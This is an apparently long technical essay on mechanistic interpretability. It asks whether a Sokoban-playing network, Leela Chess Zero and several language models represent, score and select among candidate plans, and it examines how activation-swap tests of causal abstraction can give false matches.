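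$$a_{t+1}(x,d)=g\Big(m(x,d)+r\,a_t(x,d)+p\,\big[a_t(x-d,d)+a_t(x+d,d)\big]+q\,T_t(x,d)-k\sum_{d'\neq d}a_t(x,d')\Big)$$

The term m is the board's contribution, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The squares x − d and x + d are behind and ahead of x in direction d, so the p term extends paths in a straight line both ways. T adds paths that turn, the last term makes directions compete, and g keeps the result within a fixed range. The calculation with "down" and "right" used only the r and k terms, with r = 1.5 and k = 0.5.

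With 64 squares, four directions and three ticks, this model has 768 variables per move, or 1,536 if long-term plans have separate variables. It still simplifies the network, which has three different layers and gates that control what it stores. Each layer of the network can extend a path, so a path can advance several squares in one tick.

### Swaps that would separate the two models

The published experiments add vectors, erase memory, change weights or set activations by hand. The swaps between runs described below are proposals. In each, the first model has separate variables for plans, scores and the choice, and the second has one variable for each square, direction and tick.

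| Swap | Separate plans and scores | One variable per square |
|---|---|---|
| The same route, copied from a run in which it is stronger | no change | the copied route can win |
| A strong value for a losing direction, inserted early or late | wins at any time before the selection step | wins early, loses late |
| A negative value on a distant square of the winning route | delay doesn't depend on distance | takes longer from further away |
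| The second half of a route | no prediction | a route that neither run had |

The first swap repeats the earlier distinction between swapping plan 2 and swapping E₂. Suppose "right" is winning in the base, and the source has the same board but a stronger route that starts with "down". If the copied activations hold only the plan, the base receives a plan it already has, and "right" still wins. If they also hold the plan's strength, "down" can win. This swap only tests whether the plan and its strength are separate, because a model that stores each whole route and its strength in one variable would also predict the switch to "down".

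For the second swap, we insert a value of 0.70 for "right" into the table for "down" and "right". In round 0, it beats 0.60 and goes on to win. In round 3, it loses to a value of 0.95. If the network instead kept fixed scores of 0.60 and 0.50 until a selection step, 0.70 would win whenever we inserted it.

The third swap uses a source in which a wall closes the route. We copy the negative value from the wall's square to the same square in the base and hold it there. The second model predicts a delay, because the value has to travel back along the path before the box's first push can change. A model with separate scores could also predict a delay if it computed each score square by square, so this swap is a weaker test than the first two.

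The last swap needs two levels with the same walls and targets. In the base, a box goes through a certain square to target 1. In the source, a box that starts elsewhere goes through the same square to target 2. If we copy everything beyond that square from the source into the base, the second model predicts that the base's box will go to target 2 by a route that occurs in neither run. The first model has no variable for half a plan. We could add one for each half, but that would make it more like the second model.

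A fair test of any of these needs a careful alignment. Several channels encode the same direction (six do for boxes moving down), so swapping only one would leave the others in place. Some channels mark a planned move with a negative number. Many also store the value for a square one or two squares away, so copying the same coordinates in every channel would mix up different parts of the route.

The network also receives the board as input again in every layer, and can revise a planned path after a swap. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could lock the network into one of two equally good plans. But when they imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually found a better one and followed it. A failed swap might therefore mean only that the network had time to revise its plan, so it makes sense to hold the swapped values in place or to check the next move.

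### Is it a learned optimizer?

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself runs a search. They argue that the network has counterparts of four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a heuristic for which options to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan.

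They also say that its values differ from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every move, but the path channels don't encode plan length. They call this difference benign because the network usually chooses short routes anyway.

Much of the published case against search comes from the group itself. In 2024, the researchers reported that their probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan that causes the network's actions but "very little evidence in favor of *search*". They had not found two plans represented at the same time or a mechanism for choosing between plans, and they couldn't rule out multi-step heuristics. The later work partly answers the first two points, because two routes can be active together and the inhibition between directions picks one of them.

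It is less clear that the activations evaluate anything. They fall when a path hits a wall, which is relevant to whether the plan works, but they are also higher for straight paths and fade with distance. On 40-by-40 boards, the network failed on a solvable level because its paths faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let the paths grow further, and the network solved the level. A plan's score shouldn't depend on how far a signal can travel, unless distance is part of what makes the plan good or bad. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the same work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more cautious and say that the network has "sort of a value function", though they still call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

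The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, does not seem to be a better candidate for the score, because its estimate is a single number for the position. In 2024, researchers could predict this estimate almost perfectly using a probe given the activations of the whole board, with an R² of at least 0.977. They found no pattern suggesting that probes on single squares could read the values of different plans.

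This network also represents states differently from an ordinary search program, which can represent the whole board as it would look after three pushes. The network handles each box separately, and its plan is a map of directions.

The talk defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network meets this definition if branches count as plans and strength as a criterion. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition less easily, because that definition requires an explicitly represented objective and the network's preference for routes that connect early is built into its kernels. *clarifying mesa optimization* describes an intermediate category for networks whose heuristics approximate parts of an optimization process without being a clean search. It predicts that current networks belong in this category, and the Sokoban network fits it well.

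A looser reading would include much simpler networks. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an early result from the same line of research, describes a network that appears to solve mazes by marking dead ends and spreading the marks until only the route between start and goal is left. These mazes have only one route between any two points, so there are no alternative routes to rank. The post still calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for us to learn much from it about more capable optimizers.

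The account of the Sokoban network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. Both models above describe how a single box gets its route, so even a model that passed every swap would leave out the order in which the boxes move, which can determine whether a level is solvable.

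## Do chess networks and language models represent several candidate plans?

The Sokoban network can represent two routes for a box at once, but it has no separate score for either. We know less about chess networks and language models. To compare one with a search model, a study can test whether the network represents a future action, represents alternatives to it, scores each one, or selects among them. Most of the evidence concerns only the first, and a network could represent its next three moves without comparing them with any others.

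### One line of play

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, the part that proposes moves, without the search program. The policy network is a transformer that reads one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. It has one token for each square of the board, so every square has its own activations.

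They wanted positions that are hard to judge by simple heuristics. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They kept puzzles whose best line has at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They then discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which left 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the first move sacrifices a piece.

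In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 might hold information about the rook's move before either player has moved. To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position by moving, adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network, since such changes should mostly not affect simple heuristics. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the run on the altered position into the run on the original.

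Copying the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the entry for these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the other entries to zero. A probe also predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

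These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, but they don't show how Leela arrives at the future move. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described two possibilities. The network might start from a desirable checkmate and work out how to prepare for it, or it might go through its possible moves and judge each by what could follow. Only the second requires the network to represent alternatives, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

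The experiments also measure how much the interventions weaken the network's preference for the correct move, whereas a search model predicts which move the network should play instead. Jenner said in the interview that the team had no results in which changing a future move made the network play a specific different move. The team had also chosen puzzles in which the opponent has one clear reply, so there would be only one follow-up move to look for.

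### Two lines at once

Filan suggested taking a position with two ways to give checkmate and testing whether the network switches to the other when we interfere with the one it ranks first. Jenner recalled a similar, unpublished trial on a few puzzles. Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high when just one of two winning first moves was interfered with, whichever it was, but dropped when both were. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum.

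The trial can't distinguish an "or" from a maximum because both lines end in checkmate and are worth the same. If one line were worth 9 and the other 3, blocking the first should lower the evaluation from 9 to 3 if it is a maximum, but leave it unchanged if it records only whether some line is worth at least 2. The trial also measured only the evaluation of the position, not the choice of move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied puzzles with two candidate lines more systematically. The puzzles had to be ones where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each of the next two moves on both lines a probability of at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only around 600 of about four million puzzles met these and the other conditions.

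Cruz then copied activations from altered positions, as Jenner and colleagues had done. Doing this at the target square of one line's first move consistently made the other line's first move more likely, and doing it at the target square of that line's third move often did too. The attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, without mixing the two lines.

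This is evidence that Leela represents two lines at once, but not that it compares them internally. The output layer turns the moves' raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises every other move's probability. If two moves have a probability of 50% each and we lower one's raw score by 1, the other's probability rises to 73%, even if its own score stays the same. The rival algorithm, which scores actions directly without representing plans, would produce the same rise.

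Cruz also patched the fifth move's target square, which affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks, since a probe predicted its square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's computation into features, which are patterns in the activations that often have a recognisable meaning. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features (7.05% of all the features in the two sets combined). They shared about three when one move was clearly more probable than the other, and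 about 24 when both moves started from the same square.

The features for one move also had much more influence on one another than on those for the other move. In positions with a clear favourite, the average effect was 67.1% within each move's set of features and 1.8% between the two sets. The two moves therefore seem to have largely separate pathways.

In one position, moving the queen to h7 is checkmate, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied this feature's activation to h7, as if a rook defended that square, the queen move's probability fell to 9.3%. This edit resembles changing a fact that goes into one candidate move's score. We would need the raw scores to show that the other candidates' scores stayed the same, because changing one move's score changes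 every move's probability.

Lin and colleagues also found features that are active when the network rates the whole position as very good or very bad. These can't serve as E₁ and E₂, because they give one value for the position instead of one per plan. The network does compute a raw score for every first move from the activations at the move's start and end squares. But any network with this output layer computes such scores, whether or not it evaluates the lines that follow.

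### When another route overrides the look-ahead

Leela sometimes seems to find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which move would rank first if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

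Repeating the earlier experiments on unsolved puzzles showed that the look-ahead still worked. The third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, as did the single attention entry in layer 12. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The later layers favour safer play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues added a vector at layer 13 that reduces the weight Leela gives to avoiding the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the vector led to 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes. With it, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the vector does more than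 stop later layers from overriding correct solutions found earlier.

Training did not reward these mistakes. Leela's policy network is trained to match the search program's results, and on the forgotten puzzles that program would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

A high-level model that goes only from scores to a selection to an action can't describe this behaviour. It needs a second route from the input to the output that bypasses the selection step. In the three-plan model, we can keep the rule for S and add a preference P for each action, which the network computes directly from the input. The last rule then becomes:

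output = the action with the highest P, after adding 2 to the P of plan S's first action

The base's three plans still score 5, 4 and 2 and start with left, right and straight. Suppose P is 3 for "straight" and 0 for the other two actions. Search chooses plan 1, which raises "left" to 2, but "straight" still wins with 3. In source A, let S be 2, as before, and let P be 0 for every action. Swaps from source A then give:

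| Run | Search alone | Search with a second route |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | left | straight |
| S from source A | right | straight |
| P from source A | left | left |
| S and P from source A | right | right |

A researcher who swapped only S in this network would see no change and might conclude that S is somewhere else, or that the network doesn't search. Swapping in a neutral P at the same time would reveal the effect of S. The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one algorithm, whereas here both routes operate on the same input.

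The choice of test inputs can hide the second route. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, which removed cases where a preference for safety overrides a correct solution. That was reasonable for finding look-ahead, but a high IIA on such inputs wouldn't show that look-ahead determines the move in general. A test should include inputs where the two routes favour different actions and report the results on those inputs separately.

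The results also fit a model without an early selection step, in which later layers add a safety term to every plan's score. The correct move would then lead in the middle layers only because the safety term hadn't been added yet. A large penalty on "left" would distinguish the two models. If the penalty is part of the scores, the next-best plan wins and the output is "right". If only the winner's index reaches the output, plan 2's score of 4 no longer matters, and P determines whether the output is "right" or "straight". Sandmann and colleagues don't describe exactly how the safety preference works, so either model could be correct.

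Leela also has a value head, a second output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Leela could therefore have found the right move in those puzzles by comparing the two estimates, but its policy evidently doesn't choose moves that way. The estimates also come from separate runs, so they don't show that Leela represents both scores in a single run.

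### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so a plan could be a representation of a word that it will write later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such plans in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

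This comes close to the test that Filan suggested for chess, since removing one candidate lets another take its place. It doesn't show how the model selects between them. Perhaps it uses the more active feature, so the activation represents both the candidate and its score, as in the Sokoban network. Or it may compute a new rhyme once "rabbit" is removed. We could test the first idea by leaving the "rabbit" feature unchanged and gradually strengthening the "habit" feature until the ending changes.

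Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even without that representation, so this would be forward planning only.

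One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

Setting the features for words like "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so these features seem to act partly through intermediate features that promote "an".

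Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those for another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did, so this change wasn't evidence of backward planning.

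Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found in *What's the plan?* that, in many models, adding a vector at the end of the first line can change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, we would also need to know whether the changed words prepare for the new rhyme.

Neither condition requires a model to represent alternatives. A language model can satisfy both by representing "accountant" and writing "an" because of it, even if it never represents any other occupation. In the three-plan model, this corresponds to finding the winning plan but not the other two.

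### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what probes can read with what models use in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break after the first line predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later tokens.

Ma and Rui then swapped activations between prompts with different rhymes. If the base's first line ends in "fright" and the source's ends in "fear", a successful swap makes the second line rhyme with "fear". Swapping activations at the line break produced the source's rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Most of the other models changed their rhyme when Ma and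 Rui instead swapped activations at the last word of the first line, so these models seem to refer back to that word.

Testing one attention head at a time would have missed the variable in Gemma. Swapping any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, and swapping the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word had almost none. When five heads were swapped together, the model produced the source's rhyme 57% of the time in the more specific of two tests.

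This test doesn't show that the line break holds a planned word, because any word with the right rhyme counts as a success. The activations might hold only the sound. In a search model, the sound would be part of the objective because it determines which endings are good, while a plan would be a particular ending. Suppose the source's second line ends in "appear". If the swap copies a plan, the base should end in "appear" more often than in other words that rhyme with "fear". If it copies only the sound, the base should end in whichever rhyme suits it best.

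### Scores for possible continuations

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, looked for something closer to scores. They had Qwen3-1.7B write solutions to 500 maths problems and picked one point in each solution where the next token was uncertain, with about five plausible candidates on average. For each candidate, they generated 128 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average.

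Their best probe scored 58.7% at ranking pairs of candidates by this measure, where 50% is chance. The model's next-token probabilities scored 50.9%. So the activations contain some information about which token is better, but the model hardly seems to use it when choosing at these points.

The researchers also scored each candidate in a separate run, by adding it to the text and reading the activations there, so the setup differs from one that holds three scores side by side. An ordinary run processes only the token that the model chose. When the researchers used a probe to pick tokens at up to 64 points in each solution, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, while picking randomly among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%. This shows that the information can be useful, but in this experiment the probe selected the tokens.

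*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "value neurons" that may be necessary for reasoning. Zeroing out a comparison group had no effect on accuracy, though the paper describes its interventions as preliminary. Yang and colleagues group it with studies that predict whether a partly finished solution will succeed. Such a prediction would be a single value for the current state, like the output of the Sokoban network's critic, rather than a score for each alternative.

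### Which parts have evidence?

None of these studies swapped the score of one candidate, or the index of the winner, between runs. In the table, "found" means at least one experiment supports the part, and "selection" means a comparison inside the network, before the output layer.

| Study | Represented future | Several candidates | Score for each plan | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | found | not tested | not tested | not tested |
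| Jenner's unpublished trial, in Filan | found | found in a few puzzles | not tested | not tested |
| Cruz | found | found | not tested | not tested |
| Sandmann and colleagues | found | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | found in an example | found | not tested | not tested |
| Lindsey and colleagues | found | found | not tested | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | found; backward planning not found in couplets | not tested | not tested | not tested |
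| Maar and colleagues | found | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Ma and Rui | found at the line break in one model, not found there in 13 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | not tested | not tested within one run | found weakly, for single tokens in separate runs | not tested |

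## Can a search model pass the test in a network that does not search?

Leela might not search even if it nearly always did what the search model predicts when someone swapped the scores of candidate moves between runs. A site with no effect can score well on badly chosen swaps, and a coarse model can pass easily, but even a detailed model can pass a demanding test when the network does not search. The alignment may perform the comparison that we attribute to the network. The swap may connect two parts of the network that do not normally interact. Or the search model and a different algorithm may predict the same results on the test inputs.

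### When the alignment does the work

Many alignment methods first apply a map that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. The swap replaces some of these numbers, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search the map is usually a rotation, so a variable can correspond to a mixture of neurons rather than a separate group of them. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

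Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, some map matches any algorithm exactly to any network that meets five assumptions:

- We can number the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
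- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number per layer left over.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

These are weak assumptions. For example, they proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second one.

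The proof builds the map layer by layer. It first recodes the activations so that each number in the new list identifies the whole input by itself, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The number that stands for E₂ in the source run then identifies the entire source input, and the leftover number in the base run identifies the entire base input.

A swap combines numbers from two inputs, which usually gives a list that no ordinary run produces. Ordinary runs therefore don't fix which activations the inverse map assigns to that list. The list identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's output, so the proof assigns the list activations that make the network produce the same output. Infinitely many activations produce that output, so each new list can have its own and the map stays invertible.

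When E₂ from source C is swapped into the base of the three-plan example, the search model predicts "right" because plan 2's new score of 9 beats plan 1's 5. The map turns this combination into activations that make the network go right, and for every other swap it likewise produces activations that give the predicted move. The network does not need to compare 9 with 5, because whoever built the map already made that comparison.

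The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one, using small invertible neural networks as the non-linear maps. On a version of the shape-matching task, with rotations, the algorithm with two comparisons matched the network's third layer much less well than its first. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. It exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

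The language-model results were more extreme. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues matched this model to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% at every size before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task. The largest begins to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step they tested.

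Maps of practical size have limits. One of the algorithms for the shape-matching task stores the first shape itself, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps exceeded 99% on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million didn't get above 55%. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small for the function that the proof describes.

### When a swap joins two unrelated directions

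A linear map can't store an arbitrary table of answers, but it can still produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain how, using the example of a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's outputs.

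We can put numbers on the example. Suppose the inert neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose also that one direction in the activations controls the verb, giving "is" below zero and "are" above it. Both subjects are singular, so both have a value of −0.5 in this direction. Here is what happens when we swap values from "the woman" into "the man":

| What we swap | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
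|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Gender neuron | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Verb direction | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| An equal mixture of the two | 0 | 0.5 | are |

Swapping the mixture copies the sum of the two values and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman", so both values rise by 1, and the value along the verb direction goes from negative to positive. Swapping either value alone doesn't change the verb, but a researcher who tested only the mixture would conclude that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

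Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which changes the output. Real networks needn't contain inert neurons for this to happen, since they record many facts that don't matter for the current output. If h stands for the activations, swapping one number under a linear map gives:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big[r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big]\,w$$

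The swap measures the difference between the inputs along the direction r and moves the base along the direction w. With a rotation, r and w are the same. With other linear maps, r can point along the gender neuron while w has a large component along the verb direction.

The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions aren't parallel and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Rotations need a wider separation because they can't amplify the difference. If the gender neuron's values were −0.2 and 0.2, the mixture would raise the verb direction only to −0.3, and the verb would stay "is".

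The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate all the activations and then apply a linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained them to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb, a rule that no competent English model follows. The maps had a stronger effect than rotations in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, they made the intended verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb at the best layer, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was about 12 times for both, so rotations may also find parasite features.

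The second experiment returned to the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues had used rotations to find this variable in Llama-3.1 8B, but reached an IIA of only 65%. The new maps could control the tens digit as the carry model predicts.

But the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition subtracts 7 when there is no carry. Removing the two directions that the map found for the real carry lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. Llama may have compensated for the loss, so it may still use those directions. It may also represent the carry in some non-linear way, but success with the carry model is not good evidence that Llama represents it at all.

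A search model could pass in the same way. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network chooses its moves by a shortcut, but one direction in its activations happens to track whether plan 2 scores highest, and another direction makes the network turn right. If plan 2 always starts with a right turn, a map could combine the two directions into one variable, and swapping that variable would look like swapping S. The network would turn right whenever plan 2 scored highest in the source, even though it never compares plans to choose a move.

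Researchers disagree about when such a match is an illusion. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described a related "interpretability illusion". It combines a direction that separates the inputs but can't affect the output with one that can affect the output but is normally inactive. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a real variable may also lie partly along directions that the next layers ignore. For example, a model may encode number along the equal mixture in the table, while later layers read only the verb direction. Swapping the mixture would then still be the right swap, even though it would also change a value that has no effect.

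This is a good reply to the claim that any use of an ignored direction makes a swap misleading, but it doesn't defend the example in the table. If the mixture encoded a variable that differs between "the man" and "the woman", the verb direction would differ between them in ordinary runs, but it is −0.5 in both. Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features and define the problem by whether the two directions are causally unrelated, which they acknowledge is hard to define precisely.

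We can look for the same sign in a plot of the outputs recorded after moving activations to different points in the plane that the map had found. In the two parasitic cases, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. In the case of real subject-verb agreement, each group lay in the region that produced its own verb.

### When an exact match misdescribes the network

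A simple alignment can mislead too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with no learned map. A small model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, and the output, X₅, copies X₃, so X₂ has no influence on the output. The example uses only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and the output, Y₃, copies Y₂. If we match Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅, the two models agree on both inputs and after every intervention on the intermediate variable. With (0, 0) as the input, for example, setting Y₂ to 1 changes the high-level output to 1, and setting X₃ to 1 does the same in the small model. So the chain counts as a valid abstraction, although it wrongly describes X₂ as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), the chain predicts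 0, while the small model outputs 1.

Setting X₂ by itself would expose the mistake, but it would also create an input other than the two we allowed. Search tests have the same weakness if two properties always occur together. If an asterisk marked the best plan in every test prompt, a network that only looked for the asterisk could hold the same S as one that compared scores, and swapping S would work in both.

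A search model can also pass the test with the wrong objective. Suppose every plan has a gain of 8 and w is always 1. A network that picks the lowest-cost plan then behaves exactly like one that picks the plan with the highest gain minus cost, both on ordinary inputs and after swaps of single scores. If the costs are 3, 5 and 6, the scores are 5, 3 and 2, and plan 1 wins either way. If we raise plan 2's gain to 12, its score rises to 7 and the search model picks it, but the network that picks the lowest-cost plan still picks plan 1.

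In the comments on the puzzle, one reader suggests that an explanation can be acceptable even if it holds only for some inputs, as long as it states the condition, here that X₁ equals X₂. The post's author replies that this makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good one. Another reader points out that we can always construct a second model that agrees with the first on all the inputs considered but differs on a new one. The author finds this unsurprising and thinks researchers should say more about which assumptions rule out such cases.

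In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what a system computes is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. By that standard, we should prefer the model in which X₁ causes the output, because it also predicts what happens on (1, 0). The puzzle's author agrees that faithful explanations and generalization are closely related. The remaining disagreement is about whether the definition should reject the wrong model before anyone tries a new input.

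Several matches may also be correct. Both papers by Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues that explanations of this kind are not identifiable, meaning the evidence doesn't single one out. Many algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match several parts of it.

In the earlier example of adding three numbers, with 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the two orders of addition predicted 14 and 12. Suppose a network instead keeps the three numbers in separate neurons and adds them all at once in its last layer. Replacing the first two neurons' values with those from the source gives 14, and replacing the last two gives 12. Both models therefore match the network exactly, even though it never computes the intermediate sum that either model stores.

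In this case, we can learn more by splitting the site. Swapping only the first neuron gives 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, so the two neurons still hold separate numbers. Before concluding that a group of neurons holds a finished evaluation, we should check whether its parts still hold the gain and the cost separately.

### What the specification can do about it

Several choices made before the test can reduce these risks, but each leaves some of them in place:

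| Safeguard | Alignment does the work | Swap joins unrelated directions | Inputs hide the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the class of maps in advance | helps | little help | no help |
| Hold out inputs | helps | little help | helps if they separate the algorithms |
| Swap linked variables together | little help | helps with scores | little help |
| Vary the objective | little help | little help | helps identify the objective |
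| Test rivals and networks built for the purpose | helps | helps | helps if the inputs separate the rivals |

**Fixing the maps.** The specification should say whether the map is a choice of neurons, a rotation or something more flexible, and how many numbers a swap may replace. Otherwise a researcher can keep adding flexibility until the search model passes. In the 2025 experiments, larger maps and larger swaps both raised IIA. But if the network stores its scores non-linearly, a test limited to rotations will miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Linear maps also allow parasite features.

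**Holding out inputs.** In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the sentences used to train and test the maps differed but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The earlier match in the untrained model therefore depended on names used to train the map, which testing on new sentences alone had not revealed.

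For search, the test should therefore include new plans, with new combinations of gains, costs and first actions. New plans don't rule out parasite features, which can generalize too. In one of the 2026 experiments, a map used a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, the map made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. New inputs also don't help with the puzzle if X₁ and X₂ are still equal in all of them. The inputs have to separate properties that went together before, for example by putting the asterisk on the wrong plan.

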